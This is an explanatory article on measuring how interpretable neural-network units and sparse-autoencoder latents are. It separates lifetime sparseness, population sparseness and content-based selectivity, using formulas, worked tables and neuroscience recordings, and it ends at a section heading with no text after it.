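# Separating selectivity from sparsity when measuring how interpretable a network's units are

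## What "sparse", "selective" and "monosemantic" mean for a unit in a network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple computing units. For each input, every unit produces a number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and low or zero for others. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. This is easiest when a unit is active whenever one recognisable thing, such as a dog's head, is present and inactive otherwise, because a person can then understand part of the network's computation directly from the activations.

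A common shortcut for finding elements that stand for one concept is to look for ones that are rarely active. But if an element fires on two inputs in a thousand, that count doesn't show whether the two inputs have anything in common. The practical question is still whether an element's activations on many inputs can show that it stands for one concept.

Here, "unit" means anything whose activation we can record for each input. It may be a single neuron, a channel of an image network (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below).

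### The response table

Measurement starts from a table of activations with one row per unit and one column per input. In the small example below, 1 means active and 0 means silent.

| | Dog photo 1 | Dog photo 2 | Cat photo | Horse photo | Tax form | Letter | Teapot | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
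| Animal unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real tables hold graded values and are far larger. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, filled one with the responses of 674 neurons in a visual area of the monkey brain to 806 photographs of objects. (They put the images in rows and the neurons in columns, so anyone borrowing their procedure has to turn the table round.)

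The dog unit and the mixed unit each have two ones and six zeros, in a different order. Any statistic that uses only the sizes of the activations, and ignores which input produced each one, must therefore give the two units the same value. One such statistic is firing frequency, the fraction of inputs on which a unit is active (for graded activations, active above a stated threshold). It is 0.25 for both units. The animal unit has an obvious meaning, but its firing frequency of 0.5 makes it look like the least specific of the three.

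### One concept or several

The standard example of a unit with several meanings is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, the researchers generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they ruled out a shared property. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent concept, and a good candidate in the same network is a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. Polysemantic neurons make a computation harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection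 between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on whether the definition requires its concepts to be unrelated or only distinct. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to multiple distinct concepts, and begins by taking the 80 most active neurons for each concept and measuring how far these groups overlap. Dogs and cats are distinct concepts, so a neuron like the animal unit would add to the overlap and look polysemantic. Under the wording of Olah and colleagues, which uses "unrelated", it is monosemantic, since "animal" is a coherent concept. Their wording is better, because otherwise every neuron for a general concept would count as polysemantic. It still requires a judgement about how closely related the concepts must be, and no formula settles that.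 In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a model to make this judgement. They showed GPT-5.4 the twenty images that most activated a neuron and asked whether the responses reflected a single coherent visual feature. They treat the answers as a proxy that is good for comparing populations of neurons.

Any verdict also depends on which inputs were tested. From only two photographs, we can't tell whether the dog unit detects dogs, collars or lawns. Olah and colleagues assembled seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, and still could not rule out that those neurons also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

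"Feature" is harder to define than "unit". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, since it includes odd compounds such as "cat plus car". Defining it as a property that people understand is too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structure may use chemistry nobody has yet described. They settled loosely on a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. For measurement, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has named it.

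A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. A network can then represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. As a result, individual neurons respond to mixtures of features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, hoping to undo the mixing. Its encoder takes the activations that an input produces in one layer and computes a new, usually much longer list of values, the latents, almost all of which are zero. Each latent has a fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents, using either a penalty or a fixed limit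 to keep the number low. The number of nonzero latents on an input is called L0. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, of which 116 and 93 were active, less than one per cent in each case. Researchers hope that each latent will then capture a single concept, which is also how *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) explains monosemanticity. But the training objective contains no term for meaning, so researchers must check afterwards, using a response table, whether a latent is monosemantic, as they would for any other unit.

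### Four things called sparse

The word "sparse" attaches to at least four different objects, and two of them are not in the response table at all.

| Term | Where one looks | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sparseness | Along a row | One unit, given a set of inputs |
| Population sparseness | Down a column | One input, given a set of units |
| Feature sparsity | In the data | The inputs, before any network sees them |
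| Weight sparsity | In the connections | The network, before it sees any input |

Lifetime sparseness is how unevenly one unit's activity is spread over inputs. Population sparseness is how unevenly the activity caused by one input is spread over units. In the small table, the first dog photograph activates all three units and the tax form activates one. These counts describe the response to each input rather than any particular unit. "Activation sparsity" is a looser term for having few units active, either on average or on each input.

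Rows and columns are easy to confuse because their averages agree. The mean firing frequency of the units always equals the mean fraction of units active per input, since both are the number of active cells divided by the total number of cells. But the activity can be spread differently across rows than across columns. If one of ten units fires on every input and the other nine never fire, every column is as sparse as it can be without being empty, while the only active row is not sparse at all.

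Lehky and colleagues note that earlier experimental and modelling papers in neuroscience seemed to treat selectivity and sparseness as interchangeable, and that a previous study of the same brain region had found them equal. In their larger sample, population sparseness was higher than selectivity, mainly because some neurons have a much wider range of firing rates than others. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (2016) repeated the comparison on image networks with roughly the same pictures and found the reverse order in every layer. But it used only the 674 units with the highest peak activations in each layer, which may favour units with a few extreme responses. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence about networks in general than it looks, though it is still a good reason never to report one quantity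 as if it were the other.

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data. Elhage and colleagues set it by hand when they generated synthetic inputs, before training any network. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states that making features less sparse can reduce superposition. Rare features therefore go with more mixing in the neurons, whereas researchers impose sparse activity on autoencoders to reduce mixing. A claim such as "sparsity helps interpretability" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which kind of sparsity is meant.

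Weight sparsity is how few of a network's connections are nonzero. One can count it without running the network. It doesn't limit how often a unit is active, so a neuron with only three incoming connections could still fire on every input.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The link between rare activity and meaning goes back at least to Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, who proposed that relays in the nervous system recode sensory messages to use as few impulses as possible. Common inputs get outputs with few impulses, which leaves the outputs with more impulses for unusual inputs. Barlow gave an example with two input fibres, A and B, which are both seldom active, and B rarely fires without A. The reversible code that uses the fewest impulses assigns silence to the most common state, in which neither fires, and an impulse in both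 output fibres to the rarest, B alone. One of the two output fibres must then fire exactly when A and B differ. It signals something definite, but its responses to A or to B alone are not enough to describe it adequately. Barlow expected this recoding to happen at each stage, until a single impulse corresponded to a complex feature of the scene, and speculated that at the highest level very few neurons, perhaps only one, might be active at any instant.

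Later authors have read the hypothesis as predicting high sparseness in populations of neurons, as the introduction to *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* does. But in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that the original hypothesis had over-emphasised compression and economy in neuron numbers, and that a typical compressed code would have many neurons active at once. Barlow kept an argument about overlap. An animal needs to estimate how often things happen, and it can count a thing accurately only if some element is active for that thing and little else. This is a case for units that separate one kind of input from others, and how often such a unit is active will depend on how common its input is.

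Recordings from the temporal cortex of monkeys in the 1990s measured both selectivity and sparseness. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, chose neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to their best face as to their best non-face image, and tested them on 23 faces and 45 other pictures. The responses carried on average 0.4 bits of information about which of 20 faces the monkey had seen and 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images, where certain identification would take a little over four bits. The neurons did prefer faces, but their average sparseness was 0.65, on a scale where low values mean sparse and 1 means equal firing to every image. A neuron that fired equally to about two thirds of the pictures and not at all to the rest would also score 0.65. Subtracting the spontaneous rate, which is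 the firing rate without any stimulus, lowered the average to 0.33. Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, pointed out that a neuron may be selective for a class, such as faces, without being selective for any individual within it. The animal unit is likewise selective for animals as a class but not for any particular animal.

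Interpretability researchers inherited much of this. Olah and colleagues describe several of their tests, including tuning curves, as classic methods of visual neuroscience. They added terms for what a unit responds to, which the sparseness indices do not measure.

### Two meanings of "selectivity"

Lehky and colleagues define selectivity as the kurtosis of one neuron's responses over all the images, which is high when a few responses are far from the rest. This measures lifetime sparseness. It does not depend on what the images show, and the dog unit and the mixed unit would have the same score.

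Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, use "selectivity" to mean that a unit responds more to one class than to others. Their class selectivity index is the difference between a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and its mean activation over all other classes, divided by the sum of those two means. It is 0 for a unit with the same mean activation in every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Computing it requires class labels. *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) also uses "selectivity" only for classes, and uses "sparsity" to mean that few neurons respond to a given stimulus, but describes the two as closely related.

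Dravid and colleagues depart from both. For language models, they measure the similarity between a neuron's output weights and the direction of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and define selectivity as the kurtosis of these similarities. This measure shows whether a neuron's output is concentrated on a few tokens, and doesn't use recorded activations.

From here on, selectivity means how well a unit's activity separates one kind of input from the rest. We call lifetime sparseness by its own name and note where a source calls it selectivity. Tuning breadth is how wide a range of the tested stimuli drives a unit, so low lifetime sparseness is one measure of broad tuning. Tolerance is how well a unit keeps its preferences when position, size or context changes. A content score is any score that uses what the inputs are about, not only how large the activations are.

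Class selectivity is a content score, and it easily distinguishes the dog unit from the mixed unit. With the eight inputs sorted into dogs, other animals, documents and objects, the dog unit scores 1 and the mixed unit scores 0.5. But the animal unit also scores 0.5, because it is active for two classes. With the same inputs sorted into animals and everything else, the animal unit's score rises to 1 and the mixed unit's drops to 0, although the activations in the table have not changed.

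## Computing lifetime and population sparseness

Computing sparseness indices requires only a response table, whereas class selectivity also requires labels. The same formula gives lifetime sparseness when applied to a row of the table and population sparseness when applied to a column.

### The standard formula

Take one row of the table and let r be the unit's activation on each of n inputs. The usual starting point is the Treves-Rolls ratio, which Rolls and Tovee used for their recordings:

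a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

Suppose a unit has activation 1 on a fraction p of the inputs and 0 on the others. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the mean activation and the mean squared activation both equal p, and a = p²/p = p, which is the unit's firing frequency. For graded activations, the ratio acts as a smooth version of firing frequency that needs no threshold. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every input produces the same activation, and its minimum of 1/n when only one of the n inputs activates the unit.

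The mean of r² equals the squared mean plus the variance. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by the squared mean therefore gives

a = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. (The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by n, not by n − 1.) A unit gets a low ratio when its activations vary a lot compared with their average. In an exponential distribution, where small values are the most common and larger ones are progressively rarer, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the ratio is 0.5. The average of 0.65 that Rolls and Tovee found corresponds to a standard deviation of about 73 per cent of the mean firing rate.

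Rolls and Tovee call this ratio "sparseness", which is awkward because low values mean sparse activity. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, describe it more helpfully as a measure of breadth of tuning, or density. Many later papers use a version that runs the other way and credit it to Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*:

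S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

Subtracting a from 1 makes high values mean sparse. Dividing by 1 − 1/n then gives a unit that responds to only one input a score of exactly 1, regardless of the number of inputs. A unit that responds equally to all inputs scores 0. On this scale, the average of 0.65 over 68 images becomes 0.36.

*Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (2012), a modelling paper on the first visual area of the cortex (V1), gives Vinje and Gallant's measure as 1 − a, without the division that rescales it. Omitting the division changes the result by only 0.1 per cent with the paper's 1,000 image fragments, but with four inputs it would lower the maximum from 1 to 0.75.

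The same paper illustrates the full procedure with a model of 256 units. For lifetime sparseness, the researchers applied the formula to each unit's responses to the 1,000 fragments, then averaged the 256 results. For population sparseness, they applied it to the 256 responses to one fragment at a time, then averaged the 1,000 results. In the second calculation, r runs over units, so n is the number of units.

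If a row or column contains only zeros, S is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Before computing population sparseness, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, discarded the moments when no neuron fired. Reporting how many rows or columns were left out is useful because it is easy to mistake a unit that never fires for a very sparse one.

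S also depends on the choice of zero point. Doubling every activation leaves S unchanged, but adding the same amount to every activation lowers it. One neuron in Rolls and Tovee's sample fired 20 times per second with no stimulus and stayed close to that rate for most of the pictures that did not show faces. Over those pictures its ratio was 0.81, which looks like very broad tuning, but it fell to 0.21, which looks like narrow tuning, when the researchers subtracted the spontaneous rate and set negative results to zero. Over faces, the same subtraction only lowered the ratio from 0.66 to 0.55. Rolls and Tovee preferred the raw rates, partly because theoretical models of memory capacity use the total firing that reaches each connection. Zero is a natural baseline for an artificial unit whose activation function sets negative values to zero. For other units, the writer has to say what counts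 as zero.

### Other indices

Four alternatives are common.

- **Fraction active**, taken along a row, is the unit's firing frequency. Taken down a column, with a threshold of zero and no division by the number of latents, it is the L0 of an autoencoder.
- **Excess kurtosis** is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few values lie far from the rest.
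- **The Hoyer index** compares the sum of the activations with the square root of the sum of their squares. In terms of the ratio above, it equals (1 − √a) / (1 − 1/√n). For a fixed number of inputs, it therefore always ranks units in the same order as S.
- **The Gini index** comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the activations from smallest to largest and plot the share of total activity against the share of inputs. The index is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal.

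The following table gives the values for units that are either on or off, tested on 100 inputs.

| Inputs on which the unit is active | a | S | Hoyer | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.98 | 45.0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.325 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 45.0 |

Kurtosis gives the same score to a unit that is active on only two inputs and a unit that is silent on only two, because it measures distance from the mean in either direction. It also has no fixed maximum, and it more than doubles when the number of active inputs falls from two to one. Foldiak and Endres note that researchers had studied kurtosis only for model neurons that can have negative responses, and they doubt whether it is sensible for real firing rates, which can't be negative. Lehky and colleagues used it for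 firing rates, so their figures are not comparable with values of S.

Rolls and Tovee also describe an older measure of tuning breadth, based on the entropy of a unit's responses when each is expressed as a share of their total. It ranges from 0, for a unit that responds to only one stimulus, to 1, for a unit that responds equally to all of them. In earlier work with five faces, most of their face-responsive neurons scored between 0.8 and 1. A neuron that responded equally to four of the faces and not at all to the fifth would score 0.86.

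*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria that a good measure should meet. Four of the criteria come from the economics of inequality, which explains the names. The results for four of the measures are below.

| Change to the list of activations | Sparsity should | Gini | Hoyer | Kurtosis | Number of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: move some activity from a larger entry to a smaller one | fall | yes | yes | no | no |
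| Scaling: multiply every entry by the same positive number | stay the same | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: add the same positive amount to every entry | fall | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cloning: repeat the whole list | stay the same | yes | no | no | no |
| Bill Gates: keep increasing one entry that is already large | rise | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Babies: add an entry of zero | rise | yes | yes | no | yes |

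The Gini index was the only one of the fifteen measures to meet all six criteria. The Hoyer index failed only Cloning. Hurley and Rickard concede that this criterion is debatable for some uses, and it doesn't matter when every unit is measured on the same number of inputs.

Hurley and Rickard's list includes neither the Treves-Rolls ratio a nor S, but the formulas show which of the six criteria they would meet. The ratio uses only averages, so repeating the list of responses leaves it unchanged. Moving activity from a larger entry to a smaller one keeps the mean and reduces the variance, which raises a. Adding a constant raises the mean and keeps the variance, which also raises a. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure meeting Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also meets Bill Gates and Babies, so 1 − a meets all six. S fails Cloning because it divides by 1 − 1/n, which depends on the length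 of the list. For example, a unit active on two of four inputs has an S of 0.67, but showing the same four inputs twice and counting them as eight lowers S to 0.57. With hundreds of inputs the effect is negligible.

The verdict on kurtosis applies to the version Hurley and Rickard used, which does not subtract the mean first. Lehky and colleagues used a version that does, so adding a constant to every activation has no effect on it, and it would fail Rising Tide. This insensitivity to a constant is useful if the unit's baseline is arbitrary, but misleading if zero means the unit is off.

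The fraction active is the easiest index to explain and the least informative. The lists (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) have the same number of nonzero entries, though the activity in the second is more even. Counting exact zeros is useless with noisy data, so a threshold is needed, and Hurley and Rickard note that the result then depends entirely on that threshold. Berkes and colleagues set theirs relative to the spread of the activations, at one standard deviation for their model and at the 68th percentile for real neurons. Another common choice is half of the unit's maximum response. Two papers that use different thresholds can report very different fractions for the same recordings.

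### Activations that can be negative

Many artificial units can have negative activations, and the plain formula for S doesn't work for them. If a unit has activation +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, so a is 0 and S is slightly above 1. That is higher than the value for a perfectly sparse unit, even though this unit responds equally strongly to every input.

There are two ways to handle negative values. One is to use excess kurtosis, which accepts them as they are and gives this unit −2, the lowest possible score. The other is to take absolute values first, as Berkes and colleagues do in their formula and as Hurley and Rickard assume for all their measures. S is then 0, as it should be.

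Taking absolute values loses information when positive and negative activations mean different things. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes neurons that fire above their usual rate for one visual feature and below it for another. An artificial unit could do the same with positive and negative values, and both absolute values and kurtosis would merge the two signals. It is safer to split the unit into two rows, one with its positive activations and one with the sizes of its negative activations, and compute S for each.

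S and the Gini index are both good choices for activations that are never negative, such as firing rates or autoencoder latents. S has the advantage that neuroscientists have reported it, or the ratio it comes from, for decades.

### Three tables with the same average

Three small tables show that lifetime and population sparseness can differ widely, even though S has the same form along rows and down columns. Each table has four units and four inputs. The last column gives each unit's lifetime sparseness, and the last row gives the population sparseness for each input.

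In the first table, each input activates its own unit.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Lifetime S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Population S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

For every row and every column, a is 1/4, so S is (3/4)/(3/4) = 1.

In the next table, one unit is active on everything and the other three are dead.

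| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Lifetime S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Population S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Population sparseness is still perfect, because each input activates exactly one unit. But the only live unit has a lifetime sparseness of 0, and its activation carries no information about the input. Counting the three dead units as perfectly sparse would give a misleadingly high average lifetime sparseness of 0.75.

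In the last table, all four units are active on the same single input.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Lifetime S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Population S | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | |

Every unit is now as sparse as possible over its lifetime, while the one input that gets any response activates the whole population.

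All three tables have 4 active cells out of 16, so the average fraction active is 0.25 in each, over both rows and columns. A report that "25 per cent of units are active on average" fits all three. Foldiak and Endres explain that fraction active, unlike the other indices, has the same average over rows and columns because it is linear. Each cell adds a fixed amount to the total, so the order of averaging doesn't matter. S involves squares and a ratio, and depends on how the active cells line up.

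Foldiak and Endres state that average lifetime and population sparseness are equal if the units are statistically independent, and so do Berkes and colleagues. The table with one live unit shows that independence isn't enough. Its units never change, so they are independent, yet the indices disagree completely. The units must also have similar distributions of activity. Berkes and colleagues partly allowed for this by dividing each neuron's rates by its root-mean-square rate before computing population sparseness.

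### How the two indices behave in models and brains

Lehky and colleagues credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with showing why it is important to separate the two concepts. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several codes modelled on biological vision. Three measures of population sparseness, including the Treves-Rolls ratio, agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis did not correlate with any of them across the codes. Filters that resemble the receptive fields of V1 neurons, each responding to an edge or stripe at one place and angle, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Researchers had often assumed that such filters were sparse in both ways.

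The code with the highest population sparseness consisted of principal components, which are the patterns that account for as much of the variation between images as possible. This is probably because the first few components account for most of the variation in natural images, so those few filters respond strongly to almost any image and the rest hardly respond at all, much as in the table with one live unit. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* names the general problem and measures it by how strongly the population's responses to different stimuli correlate.

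In animals, the two indices sometimes change together. Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques while stimulating both each neuron's receptive field and the area around it. Stimulating the surrounding area made individual neurons' responses more selective and sparser, increased population sparseness, and made the responses of pairs of neurons much less correlated. Lower correlation moves a population away from the pattern in which all units fire on the same input.

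Berkes and colleagues saw changes in the opposite direction. They recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, aged from eye opening to adulthood, while the animals watched film scenes. Both lifetime and population sparseness fell with age. The neurons also became more dependent on one another, which the researchers think probably caused the fall in population sparseness.

The two values can also be close. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) measured population sparseness directly by recording a large, dense group of neurons simultaneously in awake macaques. Earlier studies had inferred it from the lifetime sparseness of single neurons. The direct measurements were comparable to lifetime measurements on the same data. Only about 0.5 per cent of neurons responded at more than half of their maximum to a typical image, which was far sparser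 than earlier recordings of lifetime sparseness in macaques had suggested. Agreement in one data set therefore does not justify substituting one index for the other in another data set. Both values also depend on how many inputs and units the researcher sampled, and on whether a few units are much more active than the rest.

### Why sparseness cannot detect meaning

Lifetime sparseness, like firing frequency, can't be used to distinguish a unit with one meaning from a unit with several, even when S is very high. S depends only on the mean of r and the mean of r², and shuffling the activations along the row or swapping the labels on the inputs changes neither.

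The same holds for every index in this section. Hurley and Rickard's definition of a sparsity measure requires that the order of the entries make no difference, so a formula that solved the problem would not be a sparsity measure in their sense.

An example with 100 inputs shows the size of the error. Fifty of the inputs show animals, and two of those 50 show dogs. A unit that is active on a fraction p of n inputs has a lifetime sparseness of (1 − p)/(1 − 1/n).

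| Unit | Active on | Lifetime S |
|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | Both dog photographs | 0.990 |
| Mixed unit | One dog photograph and one tax form | 0.990 |
| Animal unit | All 50 animal photographs | 0.505 |

There are 4,950 ways to choose two inputs from 100, and only one of these pairs is the two dogs. A unit that responds only to the two inputs in any one pair scores 0.990. Ranking units by lifetime sparseness to find interpretable ones would put the mixed unit well above the animal unit, which scores about half as much.

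For a unit that detects one concept perfectly, p is the share of test inputs that contain the concept, so its lifetime sparseness measures how rare the concept is in the test set. Adding 2,400 pictures without animals raises the animal unit's score from 0.505 to 0.980, although the unit has not changed.

Like lifetime sparseness, population sparseness doesn't measure what a unit responds to. If we swap the labels on whole columns of the response table, every unit keeps its lifetime sparseness and the same population values appear in a different order. Both averages stay the same, but the apparent meaning of every unit can change, so we need a content score to detect that change.

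Training might still happen to produce networks in which sparser units are more often monosemantic. But that correlation would be a fact about those networks, and a researcher could establish it only by measuring the units' meaning separately from their sparseness.

A 2011 study of macaques measured lifetime sparseness for natural images in V1 and in two later visual areas, V2 and V4. In all three areas the responses were close to an exponential distribution, for which S is about 0.5. Neurons in higher areas generally respond to more complex features, so this similarity suggests that lifetime sparseness does not track what neurons stand for. The study also found that a code can have high lifetime sparseness however many impulses it uses, because multiplying every response by the same number leaves S unchanged.

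Berkes and colleagues showed a two-minute film to three rats while they were awake and at four depths of anaesthesia. Lifetime and population sparseness both increased as the anaesthesia deepened. Yet earlier studies they cite had found that V1 neurons are about equally selective for the angle and direction of movement of a stimulus in awake and anaesthetised animals. This comparison is indirect because the measurements of sparseness and selectivity come from different experiments. Part of the increase in sparseness may also come from counting impulses in 25-millisecond windows. As firing rates drop under anaesthesia, more windows contain no impulses, and that alone can raise lifetime sparseness.

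Rolls and Tovee studied face-responsive neurons whose responses carried far more information about faces than about other pictures, such as woodland and food. Yet the neurons' average Treves-Rolls ratio was almost the same for both, at 0.82 over the faces and 0.80 over the other pictures. With the spontaneous rate subtracted, the ratios were 0.60 for faces and 0.35 for the other pictures. A lower ratio means sparser activity, so judged by sparseness alone, these neurons would seem more finely tuned to woodland and food than to faces.

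## Checking sparseness numbers for sampling errors and always-active units

A correctly calculated sparseness index can still mislead readers about how sparse the activity is. Its value may depend mostly on how many inputs the researcher tested, which units the recording missed, or a few units that are highly active regardless of the input.

### Too few inputs or units

Strong responses are rare, so a small sample tends to miss them and makes activity look less sparse than it is. Lehky and colleagues measured this effect by drawing random subsets from their 674 neurons and 806 images. Average kurtosis rose as the subsets grew from 4 to 800 images, and rose faster as they grew from 4 to 650 neurons.

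The effect can be large. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, 66 neurons from one macaque's V1 had a population kurtosis of 2.241 when the stimuli were striped patterns. A population of 10 neurons, one from each of ten recording sessions, had a kurtosis of −0.721. Random groups of 10 drawn from the 66 neurons had values close to that of the 10-neuron population, so the difference is not evidence that the two populations use different codes. Part of the effect comes from kurtosis itself. The sparsest possible response, with a single active unit, has a kurtosis of 61.0 among 66 units, 5.1 among 10 and −0.7 among 4.

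Firing frequency has a similar problem. A unit that fires on one input in a thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of not firing on any of 100 random inputs, and would then look dead.

The remedy is to recompute the index on random subsets of increasing size. If the index is still rising at the full size, it can be compared only with values from tables of the same size. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, did this for a version of VGG, an image classifier, using up to 50,000 photographs. In the convolutional layers, lifetime kurtosis levelled off only above about 10,000 images, and population kurtosis levelled off only at about 10,000 units. In two later layers, lifetime kurtosis was still rising at 50,000 images.

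Sparseness estimates depend on the mix of inputs as well as their number. When Lehky and colleagues duplicated the responses to 100 images from the most effective quarter, mean lifetime kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. A similar change to the population data lowered population kurtosis only from 12.51 to 12.09.

### Units with different ranges of activity

Lehky and colleagues show that population sparseness can be high even when no neuron distinguishes one stimulus from another. In their example, 99 neurons fire 10 times per second to every stimulus and one neuron fires 100 times per second to every stimulus. The population kurtosis is 95.0, the same as if only one of the 100 neurons were active, and S is 0.41. If we divide each neuron's rates by its own mean, every value becomes 1 and S drops to 0.

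Lehky and colleagues made the same correction to their recordings. The table gives the medians for two of the indices they used.

| Index | Lifetime | Population, raw rates | Population, each neuron divided by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| S | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Population sparseness stayed higher than lifetime sparseness after the correction, so differences in average firing rate can't fully explain the gap. The researchers then divided each neuron's rates by their standard deviation, which gives all neurons the same dynamic range. This brought population kurtosis below the lifetime value. Removing the 10 per cent of neurons with the widest dynamic range also lowered it sharply, whereas removing the 10 per cent with the highest lifetime kurtosis had little effect. Simulated neurons with different response distributions reproduced the gap. When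 they all had the same distribution, the two indices came within 2 per cent of each other.

The researchers' conclusion that dynamic range matters much more than mean rate depends on the index. Dividing by the mean closes only about a fifth of the gap in kurtosis, but about three quarters of the gap in S. Anyone who reports S should therefore look at differences in mean activity first.

In the researchers' simulations, some divisors raised population sparseness above its raw value and others lowered it, so it is best to report both the raw and normalised values and to name the divisor.

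### When the two indices agree

Physicists call a system ergodic if one component's behaviour over time has the same statistics as the behaviour of all the components at one moment. In an ergodic population of neurons, one neuron's responses to many stimuli have the same distribution as many neurons' responses to one stimulus, so lifetime and population sparseness are equal.

Franco, Rolls and colleagues (2007), in *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*, reported such a match in the brain region that Lehky and colleagues later studied. With 20 stimuli, the Treves-Rolls ratio averaged 0.77 both for single neurons and for the population. They called the representation "weakly ergodic" because the two averages were similar.

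Lehky and colleagues suggest that the earlier sample, with 44 neurons and 20 images, was too small to reveal a difference. The gap does shrink in small subsets of their own data. Another reason is that Franco and colleagues scaled every neuron to the same mean rate before computing population sparseness, which removes most of the gap in S even in the larger data set (see the table above). The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do.

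Lehky and colleagues also checked whether they had inflated their population values by recording neurons one at a time, which misses fluctuations that neurons share. In simulations, a realistic amount of shared fluctuation lowered population sparseness by 1.8 per cent, far too little to close the gap.

Franco and colleagues inferred from the match that the neurons' tuning was uncorrelated, so knowing which stimuli one neuron prefers doesn't help predict which ones another prefers. This inference can fail for raw activations.

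| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Treves-Rolls ratio is 0.9 for both rows and both columns, although the two units have perfectly correlated tuning, because the difference in their activity levels happens to offset the similarity in their tuning. If we scale both units to the same mean, each input activates both equally and the population ratio rises to 1, while the lifetime ratio stays at 0.9. The inference is safer for scaled rates, which Franco and colleagues used.

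### The same units responding to every input

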